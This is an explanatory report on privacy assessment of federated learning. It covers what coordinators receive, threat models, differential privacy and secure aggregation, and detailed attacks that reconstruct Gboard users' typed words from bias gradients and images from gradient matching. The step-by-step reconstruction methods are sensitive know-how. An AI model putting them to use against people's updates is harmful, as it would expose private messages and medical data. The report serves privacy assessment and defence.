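# Assessing privacy leakage in federated applications: what the coordinator may receive, and whether raw data may ever leave participants

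## What a federated application sends to its coordinator

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data held by many separate participants, without first gathering the data in one place. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a central coordinator, which combines the results into a shared model. Most papers call the participant a "client" and the coordinator a "server". *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name and basic algorithm. Google has since used it to train next-word prediction and emoji suggestions for Android phones, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), hospitals have trained models together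 on medical records, and banks have done the same with financial data to detect fraud.

The same arrangement can test an existing model or compute a statistic without any training, so "federated application" is the broader term. In the classic design, the raw data (the original typed text, scans or table rows) stay with the participant. The participant still sends many other things to the coordinator, and the application's privacy depends on them.

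### One training round

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical training round into five steps:

1. The coordinator selects participants from those available. A phone usually offers itself only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network.
2. The selected participants download the model's current parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a program to run.
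3. Each participant runs the program on its own records and obtains a model update.
4. The coordinator collects the updates and combines them, often ignoring participants that respond too late.
5. The coordinator changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

In a typical phone application, 50 to 5,000 devices take part in a round, and training needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

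The local computation comes in two main versions. Let $w_t$ stand for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of records that participant $k$ holds, and $n$ for the total across the round's participants. $F_k(w)$ is the loss, a measure of the model's average error on participant $k$'s records, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. In FedSGD each participant computes a single gradient, the list of numbers showing how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and the coordinator applies the weighted average:

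$$g_k=\nabla F_k(w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,g_k$$

In FedAvg the participant does more work before it reports. It splits its records into batches of size $B$, takes a correction step on each batch $b$, and passes over the whole set $E$ times. The coordinator then averages the parameters that the participants end up with:

$$w^k\leftarrow w^k-\eta\nabla\ell(w^k;b),\qquad w_{t+1}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^k_{t+1}$$

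Here $\ell(w^k;b)$ is the loss on one batch. A participant takes $E\,n_k/B$ steps per round, so one with 600 records, batches of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps. FedSGD is the special case of one pass with all the records in one batch. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to reduce communication, and in their experiments it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

The number of local steps also matters for privacy. A FedSGD participant gains no privacy by returning its new parameters instead of its gradient, because the coordinator knows $w_t$ and $\eta$ and can compute $g_k=(w_t-w^k_{t+1})/\eta$. After 240 local steps, the same calculation gives a sum of 240 gradients, and all but the first come from intermediate models that the coordinator never received. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this multi-step training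 by itself offers some resistance to the most practical kind of reconstruction attack. But engineers tune $B$ and $E$ for speed and accuracy, so a later switch to one pass over one batch would remove this protection without anyone deciding anything about privacy.

Federations of phones and federations of organisations differ enough that results from one do not carry over easily to the other. Avent and colleagues call them "cross-device" and "cross-silo". A cross-device federation may draw on as many as ten billion devices. The coordinator has no fixed identifier for each phone, a given phone will probably take part only once in a task, and 5% or more of the phones in a round drop out. A cross-silo federation typically has 2 to 100 members, such as hospitals or banks. Each member is identifiable by name, almost always reachable and able to take part in every round.

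It is unclear whether a phone's update or a hospital's is more exposed. A phone's update usually concerns one person, but the coordinator may see it only once, among thousands of others. A hospital's update combines many patients' data, but the coordinator can collect hundreds of successive updates from the same named hospital, all computed on much the same records, with few other participants' updates to obscure them.

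### What leaves a participant

Research on leakage has focused on the model update, but working systems send much more, partly because the training method requires it and partly to keep the system running.

| Item | What it consists of | Why the coordinator receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients or weights | The model update itself | To improve the shared model |
| Normalisation statistics | Means and variances of values inside the network | Some networks store them alongside the weights |
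| Example counts | The number of records, $n_k$ | To weight the average |
| Label counts | Records per class, such as 40 scans with a tumour and 1,960 without | To detect imbalance between participants |
| Loss and accuracy | The model's error on local records | To judge whether training works |
| Summary statistics | Averages, ranges, histograms | To check data quality, or as the purpose of the application |
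| Intermediate activations | A network's partial outputs for individual records | To train across participants that hold different facts about the same people |
| Error logs | Messages from the training program | To find faults |
| Device identifiers | Phone model, software version, network address, organisation's name | Compatibility and security |
| Time and fact of participation | Check-ins, starts, finishes, failures | Scheduling and monitoring |

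McMahan and colleagues warned about the first row in a footnote to the founding paper. Suppose a model treats text as an unordered collection of words, and a phone returns the gradient over everything its owner has typed. A word the owner never used contributes nothing to the error, so its entries in the gradient are zero. The non-zero entries therefore reveal exactly which words the owner typed. McMahan and colleagues thought the sum of many gradients from a denser network would be harder to attack, though attacks would still be possible.

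Several of the smaller items make the update easier to exploit. Normalisation statistics describe the batch that produced them, so an attacker can discard candidate images that do not fit. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024), a survey of reconstruction attacks, reports that knowing the batch statistics makes reconstruction more accurate and more stable. Label counts can leak even from a participant that withholds them, because many attacks restore the labels from the gradient before reconstructing the images, as Guo and colleagues describe.

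Counts and metrics also disclose information. In *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021), Apple promises that data in its system's on-device store never leave the phone. The phone does send evaluation metrics, model updates with added noise and, as routine health telemetry, the total number of records in the store. That number is a rough measure of how heavily the owner uses the application. *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, suggests that the coordinator could check data quality by requesting statistics about the local data and give some participants' models more weight accordingly. This check is sensible, but the statistics would also disclose information about participants' data.

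Participants exchange intermediate activations when they hold different columns of the same table. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bank and a retailer in one city with overlapping customers. Neither can compute a full prediction alone, so they exchange intermediate results to help calculate each other's gradients. A gradient usually averages over a batch, but an activation may belong to a single customer's row, so activations deserve at least as much suspicion.

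Logs are the easiest item to overlook. NVIDIA FLARE, a software framework for federated learning, can copy each participant's ordinary and error logs to the coordinator while a job runs, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *Live Log Streaming*. The coordinator files the logs under the participant's name and, if a job manager is running, stores them permanently with the job. FLARE permits this copying by default, and a site that objects must turn it off in its own configuration. If a hospital's training script prints the patient row on which it failed, raw data leave the hospital in the error log, even if the application was designed to send only gradients.

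Phones in Google's system also sent operational data. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) lists the device's state when training started, how often and how long training ran, memory use, errors, phone model, software versions, and an event for every stage of a round. The paper says these entries contain no personally identifiable information. The phones prove that they are genuine devices without revealing the user's identity.

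Even so, the pattern of participation can be informative. McMahan and colleagues observed that speakers of American English are likely to plug in their phones at different times from speakers of British English. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, went much further. They considered a coordinator that sees only the sum of the updates in each round, and wrote those sums as

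$$G_{\text{sums}}=P\,G_{\text{individual}}$$

where each entry of $P$ is 1 if a given user took part in a given round and 0 if not. Recovering $P$ from the sums alone is intractable at realistic sizes. But if the coordinator also knows how many times each user took part in, say, every ten rounds, the possibilities shrink enough for a solver to find $P$, and ordinary least squares then gives the individual updates. The attack worked with up to thousands of users. It assumes that the coordinator can hold the model fixed over many rounds, and the researchers generated the participation records themselves, so it does not show that any deployed system leaked. It does show that a counter kept for battery management can belong in a privacy assessment.

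### Who might look, and what they could learn

The coordinator sees the most, since everything in the table above arrives there. Other participants see each version of the shared model they download and can compare successive versions. In a federation of two hospitals, either one can subtract its own contribution from the average to obtain the other's, provided it knows the averaging weights. Avent and colleagues divide recipients of the finished model into engineers, who may see many versions from several training runs, and the public, who may receive the model on hundreds of millions of devices. Anyone who takes full control of one such device can inspect the model's parameters directly.

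Intruders may also break into any of these places or listen to the network. *FLARE* (2025), a paper that shares its name with NVIDIA's software, describes an outsider who records encrypted Wi-Fi traffic and infers from its pattern which type of neural network the devices are training. This doesn't directly disclose anything about a person, but it can help someone plan another attack.

An observer's behaviour matters as much as its position in the system. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn all it can from what it receives. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) interprets this practically as an attacker who cannot deploy new code on the server but may store and analyse everything that arrives there. A malicious coordinator alters the model or the protocol to extract more information. Participants can also be malicious.

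Researchers disagree about how serious a threat a malicious coordinator poses. Shi and colleagues call the threat realistic and far more invasive, because malicious attacks can work on arbitrarily large batches where those by an honest-but-curious coordinator fail. Guo and colleagues consider the attacks impractical because participants can easily detect a tampered model. The risk seems to depend largely on whether anyone checks the models participants receive, which a hospital's technical staff could do but a phone's owner will not.

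Britain's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU), a government body, published *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* in 2024. The document advises developers to assess the risk of an attacker observing gradients, changes in the model over time, or a single participant's update, or manipulating the model.

Such an observer might learn three kinds of information. The first is the training records, and recovering them is called reconstruction. For example, the coordinator receives an update from a phone and works out that its owner typed "running late, the biopsy took longer". Reconstruction from a gradient or model update is usually called gradient inversion.

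Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in the data. For example, an employer that already has an employee's blood-test results might discover that those results helped to train a model at an addiction clinic, and so learn that the employee was a patient there. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also lists a variant in which the attacker tries to work out whether a person contributed any data, rather than a particular record.

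Property inference concerns a participant's data as a whole. A bank that helps train a shared fraud model might infer that a rival has an unusually large share of customers in arrears, without learning anything about any individual customer. The same survey describes attacks of this type that use only the shared model and work even with secure aggregation.

### Two protections

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the coordinator learn the sum of many participants' updates without seeing any single one. It does not limit what the coordinator can infer from the sum.

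Differential privacy supplies a limit of that second kind. It applies to a procedure $A$ that turns a dataset into a result, such as a trained model, and that includes some random noise. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one of them lacks all the records of one participant. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

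$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Differential privacy requires that no outcome become much more likely because one participant joined. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits the increase, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. Ignoring $\delta$, suppose a revealing result would occur 10% of the time without Maria's phone. With her phone included, it can occur at most about 27% of the time if $\varepsilon=1$. If $\varepsilon=10$, it can occur almost every time, so the limit rules out very little. A claim that an application "uses differential privacy" is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $\varepsilon$.

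The strength of the test also depends on how the two datasets differ. Avent and colleagues point out that removing a whole participant is a stronger test than removing one record, because one phone may hold many records about its owner. In a federation of hospitals, each participant is a hospital, so a privacy guarantee for patients must specify whether it covers one record or everything the hospital holds on one patient.

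*FPLIER* (2026), a paper on a federated method for biomedical data, explains that secure aggregation keeps individual updates from the coordinator, while differential privacy bounds what anyone can infer from the aggregate or the released model. Strong differential privacy guarantees require more noise, which may make the model less useful, particularly for biomedical data with very many variables.

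### The rule that raw data must never leave

The definition that Avent and colleagues proposed in 2019 includes a rule that was central to the field for years and has good reasons behind it: "Each client's raw data is stored locally and not exchanged or transferred."

A participant that sends its records to the coordinator cannot take them back. It can ask the coordinator to delete them, but it usually cannot check that the coordinator has done so, including in backups. While the coordinator has a copy, it can use the records for new purposes. Messages collected to improve a keyboard could also be used to target advertisements, whereas a gradient for the keyboard model is of little use for anything else. The EDPS lists protection against unlawful re-purposing as a benefit of federated learning.

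Thieves can also steal a central copy, and courts can order a company to disclose it. The EDPS considers it very unlikely that one breach would expose all the training data when no central store exists. A legal demand can't make a company hand over messages it never received. Someone could still seize or hack a phone, but each phone would yield only one person's data.

Raw data also often contain far more than the task needs. McMahan and colleagues mention that what people type on a phone includes passwords, web addresses and private messages, and that even an "anonymised" dataset can put people at risk when combined with other data. They argue that a model update contains less information than the raw data and that the coordinator can discard it after use.

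Avent and colleagues considered sending data to a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the operator should be unable to read. They strongly preferred that participants send it gradients rather than raw examples, because an attacker who broke the protection would then obtain only gradients. Two of them, Zachary Garrett and Daniel Ramage, also co-wrote the 2026 Google paper, in which phones upload encrypted raw training data to such an environment.

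These are strong reasons to keep raw data local as a precaution, but they do not establish that an application that does so is private. McMahan and colleagues relied on the fact that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, but an update computed on one short message may contain nearly as much. Avent and colleagues, who wrote the rule into their definition, also acknowledged that the basic design offers no formal guarantee of privacy. The EDPS warns developers not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous. It adds that reconstruction is complicated and succeeds only for a fraction of the training data, so it would also be wrong to assume that every update exposes its records.

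An application can comply with the rule that raw data stay with participants whether it sends the coordinator a named patient's gradient, computed on a single scan, together with an error log, or reveals only a noisy sum over 5,000 phones. By 2024, Daly and colleagues at Google had proposed a definition of federated learning that does not require local storage. Its criterion is participants' control over their data, the computations that may use them, and how anonymous the results are. They also wrote that calling a system federated learning has never been enough to describe its privacy.

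Four questions fill in what the rule omits, and each of the eight cases that follow answers them:

1. What left the participant?
2. Who could see it?
3. What could that observer recover, and on what assumptions?
4. What did the people responsible decide or change?

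## Words typed on a phone: Google's keyboard model

Gboard is Google's keyboard app for Android, with more than five billion downloads. It suggests the next word as the user types, and Google was an early user of federated learning to train the model that makes these suggestions. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) showed that one phone's model update reveals most of the typed words used to compute it, and sometimes the sentences.

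The system they studied is no longer in use. Google added formal privacy guarantees and some secure aggregation from 2022, and Daly and colleagues report that Gboard's current system uploads encrypted training data instead of gradients. But the attack needs very little computing and relies on a property of the output layer that many word-prediction models share, so an assessor may well encounter it elsewhere.

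### The model

Suliman and Leith had no access to Google's servers and worked with the model that Google ships to phones. Their earlier paper, *Gradient Information From Google GBoard NWP LSTM Is Sufficient to Reconstruct Words* (2022), describes how they obtained it. They unlocked a Pixel 2 phone, copied the dictionary and the network out of the app's private folder, and rebuilt the network in software that can compute gradients. The rebuilt version gave the same outputs as the original.

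The dictionary has 9,502 entries, including a marker for the start of a sentence and another for any word outside the dictionary. The model turns each typed word into a list of 96 numbers, called an embedding. A recurrent layer of 670 units reads the embeddings in order and keeps a running memory of the sentence so far. The model compresses that memory to 96 numbers, $h$, and computes a score for every dictionary entry as the possible next word:

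$$z=Wh+b$$

The list $b$ holds one number per entry, called its bias, which raises or lowers that word's score regardless of the sentence. The attack recovers the typed words from the changes in these 9,502 biases.

The attacker in the paper is an honest-but-curious coordinator. It holds the model it sent out, $w_0$, and the model one phone sent back, $w_1$.

### Why the biases reveal the words

Let $p_{s,i}$ be the probability that the model gives to word $i$ at position $s$ in the text, and let $c_s$ be the word the owner typed there. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and training reduces the loss $J$:

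$$p_{s,i}=\frac{e^{z_{s,i}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{s,j}}},\qquad J=-\sum_s\log p_{s,c_s}=\sum_s\Big(\log\sum_j e^{z_{s,j}}-z_{s,c_s}\Big)$$

A small increase in the bias $b_i$ increases the score $z_{s,i}$ equally at every position. The first term in the bracket then grows at the rate $p_{s,i}$. The second term subtracts 1 at each position where the owner typed word $i$, and nothing elsewhere. If the owner typed the word $m_i$ times in all, the gradient is

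$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b_i}=\sum_s p_{s,i}-m_i$$

This is the word's expected count under the model minus its actual count. For a word the owner never typed, $m_i$ is zero, so the gradient is positive because softmax probabilities are always above zero. For a typed word, the gradient is usually negative because the model rarely predicts a word with full confidence.

The gradient for a typed word can also be positive, and then the attack misses it. Suppose a phone holds 1,000 words of text, the model gave "the" an average probability of 4%, and the owner typed it 30 times. The gradient is then $40-30=+10$, so the attacker misses the word. The attack therefore tends to miss common words, which are also the least revealing. Without added noise, it never reports a word the owner didn't type, because only typed words can have a negative gradient.

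Extra local training does not remove the signal. Each step of plain gradient descent lowers the bias of any word absent from the phone's text, so that bias ends lower than it started however many steps the phone takes. For this output layer, an assessor therefore can't rely on the resistance that Guo and colleagues found in multi-step training.

### A worked example, and a sign error

Suliman and Leith trained the model for one step on the sentence "learning online is not so private", with a learning rate of 0.001. They list the only six biases with negative values:

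| Word | Printed value | Divided by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| learning | −0.000995 | −0.995 |
| online | −0.000994 | −0.994 |
| is | −0.000998 | −0.998 |
| not | −0.000994 | −0.994 |
| so | −0.000997 | −0.997 |
| private | −0.000995 | −0.995 |

The right-hand column fits the formula. The owner typed "learning" once, so a gradient of −0.995 means the model had assigned the word a total probability of about 0.5% across the whole sentence.

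The paper labels the printed values as $w_1-w_0$, the returned model minus the original, and that label is wrong. Gradient descent moves each parameter against its gradient:

$$w_1-w_0=-\eta\,g$$

The gradient $g$ is negative for typed words, so their biases must rise, as they should when training makes those words more likely. The printed numbers are the gradient times the learning rate, or $w_0-w_1$. The earlier paper confirms this with raw gradients for a nearly identical sentence, which are also negative (−0.9997 for "learning"). Suliman's (2026) doctoral thesis, *A Study of Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning Systems*, derives the gradient formula clearly but repeats the mislabelled table.

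The slip does not weaken the attack, but it could mislead a tester who follows the method as printed. Keeping the entries where $w_1-w_0$ is negative would give the tester the roughly 9,500 words the owner did not type, and the tester might conclude that the update was safe.

### Recovering the order of the words

A set of words can be sensitive by itself, for example if someone searches it for keywords. To recover sentences, Suliman and Leith used the fact that a model trained on a few messages becomes more inclined to repeat them. The procedure has four steps:

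1. Give the returned model $w_1$ the start-of-sentence marker and one of the recovered words.
2. Take its predictions for the next word, set the probability of every word outside the recovered set to zero, and choose the most likely of the rest.
3. Add that word and repeat until the sentence is complete.
4. Start again from each of the other recovered words.

This produces one candidate sentence per recovered word, which is far too many. The attacker ranks them by how much less surprising each became through training. The log-perplexity of a sentence under a model $w$ adds up the model's surprise at each word, and the score is the relative fall from the old model to the new:

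$$PP_w=-\sum_s\log \Pr(x_s\mid x_0,\dots,x_{s-1};w),\qquad \text{score}=\frac{PP_{w_0}-PP_{w_1}}{PP_{w_0}}$$

If a candidate's log-perplexity falls from 20 to 8, its score is 0.6. A grammatical sentence that the owner never typed may have a low perplexity under both models, but its perplexity should fall less.

The attacker keeps as many of the top candidates as there were messages in the training data. Suliman and Leith knew that number in the experiments, and a real coordinator often knows it too, from the example counts that participants report.

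A single gradient step may change the model too little for this to work. The coordinator can then enlarge the step on its own computer, with nothing further from the phone, by replacing $w_1$ with $w_1+s(w_1-w_0)$ for some factor $s$. For FedSGD, this is equivalent to training with a learning rate $1+s$ times as large.

### How much the experiments recovered

Suliman and Leith simulated phones holding 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 messages from a collection of American English texts. Each message was four words long, about the average in Google's training data. They measured word recovery with the F1 score, which combines the share of recovered words that were correct with the share of typed words that the attack found. For sentences, they used the Levenshtein ratio, which counts word-level edits and gives 100 for a perfect match. The guess "how hello are you" scores 76 against "hello how are you".

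The F1 score stayed high for every amount of text and for both full-batch and 32-message training, and longer training did not reduce it. The main limit was the dictionary, since slang and unusual names appear only as the unknown-word marker. The earlier paper gives exact figures for a single gradient computed over several messages at once:

| Messages in the gradient | Four-word texts | Eight-word texts | Tweets of ten or more words |
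|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| 16 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| 48 | 91.8% | 85.8% | 88.5% |

These figures are the shares of words recovered, with some help from a spell checker. Suliman and Leith conclude that batching is no defence. It reduces recovery slightly, probably because common words are harder to detect in a larger body of text, but an attacker still gets 86% of the words.

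The evidence on sentences is weaker. Reconstruction improved as the simulated phone made 50, 100 and then 1,000 passes over its messages, because the model memorised more of them. There is little reason to make 1,000 passes on a real phone. After a single pass, the exaggerated step sometimes gave good sentences. The earlier paper used a different method on single four-word messages, testing every order of the words to find the one whose gradient fitted best. This put 78.7% of 155 text messages in perfect order, but the number of orders grows from 24 for four words to more than 3.6 million for ten.

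Suliman and Leith also tried a gradient-matching method that other researchers had developed for images, which adjusts a dummy input until its gradient resembles the real one. After 1,000 rounds, it reconstructed "how are you" as "how are venue". The bias attack does better on text because it reads the words directly instead of searching for them.

### Noise added on the phone

Google added noise at the server, after the updates had arrived, so the noise could not protect against an attacker who saw an individual update before that step. Suliman and Leith therefore tested adding noise on the phone instead.

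In one version, the phone added noise at every training step. With 256 messages, 1,000 passes and noise of standard deviation 0.001, the attack returned about 600 words, only about 300 of them real. But the biases of the real words had moved furthest, so a simple cut-off removed most of the false ones. With the cut-off, the attack did almost as well at a noise level of 0.1 as without noise. Even that level adds little noise to the finished model, because the learning rate multiplies it by 0.001. Over the 8,000 steps of such a run, the noise builds up to only about 0.01 in each parameter.

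In the other version, the phone added noise once, to the finished parameters. After multi-step training, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or more spoiled the attack even with the cut-off. After a single gradient step, the attack still worked with noise of up to 0.0001. The worked example helps explain these limits, because one typed word moved its bias by about 0.001 in one step. Noise of 0.0001 hardly hides a change of that size, but noise of 0.01 hides it well.

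Suliman and Leith's experiments show that certain amounts of noise on one person's update fail to stop the attack. They draw a much broader conclusion, that differential privacy is not an effective countermeasure because noise strong enough to stop the attack also ruins the model. They may well be right about noise that each phone adds alone, but they did not limit the size of the updates, calculate a privacy budget, or report the noisy models' accuracy.

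### From an update to a named person

Recovered words do more harm if the attacker knows who typed them. Suliman and Leith pointed out that Google tags most operational data from Android phones with an identifier called the Android ID. Other messages link that ID to the phone's serial number and the owner's Google account, which often has a phone number or payment card attached. Leith (2021), in *Mobile Handset Privacy*, had already found that Android phones send hardware and SIM identifiers to Google and keep sending telemetry after the user opts out.

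Suliman, Leith and Halimi (2023), in *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, tested whether federated learning activity could also be linked to a user's account. They passed a Pixel 4a's network traffic through a computer that could decrypt it, and set up a fake coordinator that gave the phone an empty task. Gboard logged its work on the task, and the log message went to Google with the Android ID, a timestamp accurate to the millisecond and the researchers' name for the task. A coordinator that kept both updates and logs could use the task name and time to match an update to a log entry, then use the entry's Android ID to identify the account.

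This complicates Google's assurance, mentioned in the previous section, that its log entries contain no personally identifiable information, because the message carrying an entry may contain such information even if the entry doesn't. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) add in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, a Google white paper, that the training service keeps telemetry without persistent device identifiers and discards network addresses before aggregation. Both accounts could be accurate, because the Dublin researchers saw only what left the phone, not what Google stored or matched.

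Suliman and colleagues found another flow that an inventory could easily miss. Before a training round, Google's protocol lets the server request that a phone run a short computation on local data to determine whether the phone is eligible. The phone returns the result without aggregation.

None of this work observed an actual leak. The updates in the 2022 experiments came from simulated phones, and the 2023 study intercepted telemetry about an empty task. The attack also requires access to an individual person's update, so its relevance to Gboard depended on how Google's servers handled updates on arrival.

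### What Google deployed, and noise on a sum

In 2022 Suliman and Leith wrote that Gboard did not use secure aggregation, although Google researchers had proposed it six years earlier. The white paper of June 2023 describes several layers of protection:

- **Access rules.** The server combined updates immediately and did not log individual ones, and Google's staff could not look at them. Internal permissions and code review enforced this.
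- **Noise on the combined update.** Google first released a language model with a formal differential privacy guarantee in February 2022, for Spanish. By mid-2023 it required differential privacy for every new language model it trained this way.
- **Secure aggregation.** Google had released a small typing-correction model trained with it. In June 2023 it released its first language model to combine it with differential privacy, for next-word prediction in US English.

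Noise added to a sum works quite differently from the noise that Suliman and Leith tested. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), at least 6,500 phones took part in each round. If the length of an update (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) exceeded 5, the phone scaled it down to 5. The server then added noise with a standard deviation of $7\times5=35$ to every parameter of the summed updates.

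In the bias attack on that noisy sum, the attacker might somehow know the updates of all the other phones in the round and subtract them. Even then, if the remaining person's entire allowance of 5 fell on the bias of a single word, the attacker would get the sign right only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A real update spreads its allowance over millions of parameters, so the signal for each word is far smaller. The cut-off doesn't help the attacker either, because the largest values in the result are noise. A phone that takes part repeatedly gives the attacker more to average, so Google made phones wait between two and six days before contributing again.

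The model stays accurate despite this noise because each round averages updates from many phones. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The noise in the average is almost the same in both cases, and the final accuracy was similar or slightly better with the larger rounds. But the noise in the larger rounds is 13 times as large relative to any one person's contribution. If each phone had to add noise of 35 to its own update, the noise in the sum would be about 80 times as large ($\sqrt{6500}$), which is why protecting each update separately reduces accuracy so much more.

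In live tests, the US English model with differential privacy performed almost as well as the earlier model without it. Users picked its suggestions 0.39% less often, but its accuracy was 0.11% higher. Noise therefore does help when it is added to a large sum and the attacker sees only the result.

The formal guarantees varied widely, however. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report that by February 2024 all of Gboard's neural next-word models had a formal privacy guarantee, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. A value of 0.994 is a strong limit, but at 13.69 one person's participation could make an outcome around 880,000 times as likely, which guarantees almost nothing. Xu and Zhang note that practical tests suggest better privacy than these worst-case figures imply. The strongest result, for Brazilian Portuguese, needed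 more than 12,000 phones per round and a limit of two contributions per phone in 2,000 rounds, which a smaller language community can't easily match.

Secure aggregation without noise protects this model's users less than one might expect. Suliman and colleagues ran the word attack on the plain sum of several simulated phones' updates, and it still recovered the words as the group grew. When they removed the biases from the output layer, recovery fell with group size. The sum reveals that someone in the group typed a word but not who, and the users of thousands of phones will together have typed most of the dictionary, so they go too far in concluding that secure aggregation appears to add no privacy when the biases are present. Removing the biases is still an easy precaution for a designer who can do without them.

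Adding noise to the sum also did not stop a coordinator from reading individual updates before it added the noise. Only secure aggregation protected against that, and it slowed training noticeably. In February 2024, Xu and Zhang listed only two next-word models that used secure aggregation, one for Spanish in Spain and one for English in the US. For speakers of other languages, protection from the attack that Suliman and Leith described still depended on Google following its own access rules.

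## Images recovered by matching gradients, and how often it works

Suliman and Leith could read typed words from Gboard's updates because the model had a separate bias for every word. Image models have no parameter for each possible picture, so an attacker usually has to search for a participant's photographs or scans, unless the network's first layer allows them to be calculated exactly. The usual search method, gradient matching, has recovered recognisable images in many experiments, but researchers disagree about how often it would work against a real application.

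### How the search works

Suppose a hospital computes a gradient $g^*$ on one scan and returns it. The coordinator has the same model, so it can compute the gradient that any other image would have produced. It then looks for an image whose gradient matches:

1. Infer the scan's label, such as "tumour", from the gradient. This is usually easy unless the batch contains several images of the same class.
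2. Start with a guess $x$ made of random noise.
3. Compute $g(x)$, the gradient that the model gives for the guess and that label.
4. Measure the distance between $g(x)$ and $g^*$.
5. Work out how a small change in each pixel would affect the distance, and adjust the pixels to reduce it.
6. Go back to step 3, usually thousands of times.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the method in 2019, and Geiping and colleagues gave it its most widely used form in 2020. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, use that form, in which the attacker looks for the image $x$ with the lowest score

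$$J(x)=d\big(g(x),g^*\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x),\qquad d(a,b)=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction, whatever their lengths $|a|$ and $|b|$. In a model with two parameters, a true gradient of (3, 4) and a guess's gradient of (4, 3) have a distance of $1-24/25=0.04$, while (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a distance of 0. TV is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is high for random noise and low for most photographs, so this term, weighted by $\lambda$, steers the search towards smooth images.

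Researchers score recovered images in several ways, including PSNR and LPIPS. PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the typical error is a tenth of the full range from black to white, and at 10 dB it is about a third. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images, and it is 0 if they are identical. Good reconstructions have a high PSNR and a low LPIPS. Neither score measures whether a viewer could recognise a face or read the date on a scan.

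### What the coordinator needs to know

Many attacks use more than the gradient. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review with its own experiments, ranked the extra assumptions by how easily a coordinator could satisfy them:

| Level | What the coordinator has | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gradient, the model, the image size and the number of records | Any attack needs these |
| 1 | General knowledge, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels | Rules out noisy guesses |
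| 2 | Knowledge of what the participant's data are like | The coordinator can train a generator that produces only plausible images |
| 3 | The participant's learning rate, batch size and number of passes | The coordinator can imitate the local training |
| 4 | Normalisation statistics for the batch | Rules out guesses with different statistics |
| 5 | Willingness to alter the model or the protocol | The gradient can be made to reveal more |

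Du and colleagues consider the gradient and general knowledge readily available. They call knowledge of the data, the training settings and the normalisation statistics strong assumptions. They regard tampering as unrealistic because participants could notice it.

This ranking fits the research literature better than it fits any particular application. Participants often download the training program from the coordinator, which then knows the learning rate and batch size because it chose them. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats these settings as known. Normalisation statistics also reach the coordinator if the network stores them with its weights and participants return both. So a developer should work out the level from what the application sends.

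### Why many attacks fail

Du and colleagues tested attacks by an honest-but-curious coordinator and found them fragile in several ways. For example, the attacks recovered images less accurately when participants took more local training steps. The researchers measured the perceptual difference between recovered and original images with LPIPS, and counted anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. Direct matching achieved an LPIPS of 0.019 from a single gradient computed on four CIFAR-10 images (32×32-pixel photographs), 0.123 after two local steps, and 0.252 after eight.

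Attacks also failed when the participant split its data into several mini-batches, and knowing the batch size barely helped. Guo and colleagues found that knowing the training settings did help, but not enough to produce good images. In one test with two passes and batches of 16, the coordinator achieved 15.2 dB when it could imitate the local training, compared with 11.6 dB when it treated the update as a single gradient.

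Models also became harder to attack as training progressed. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks over 100 rounds of training. For one, VGG-11, the PSNR of the recovered images stayed below 10 dB after about round 15. Guo and colleagues explain that a trained model produces similar gradients for different images, which makes it harder to tell the right guess from a wrong one.

In Du and colleagues' tests, gradient matching worked well for images smaller than 64×64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, but poorly beyond those limits. Even a roughly correct reconstruction could lack the sensitive part. The attacks recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and the background of a picture but not the numbers in front of it.

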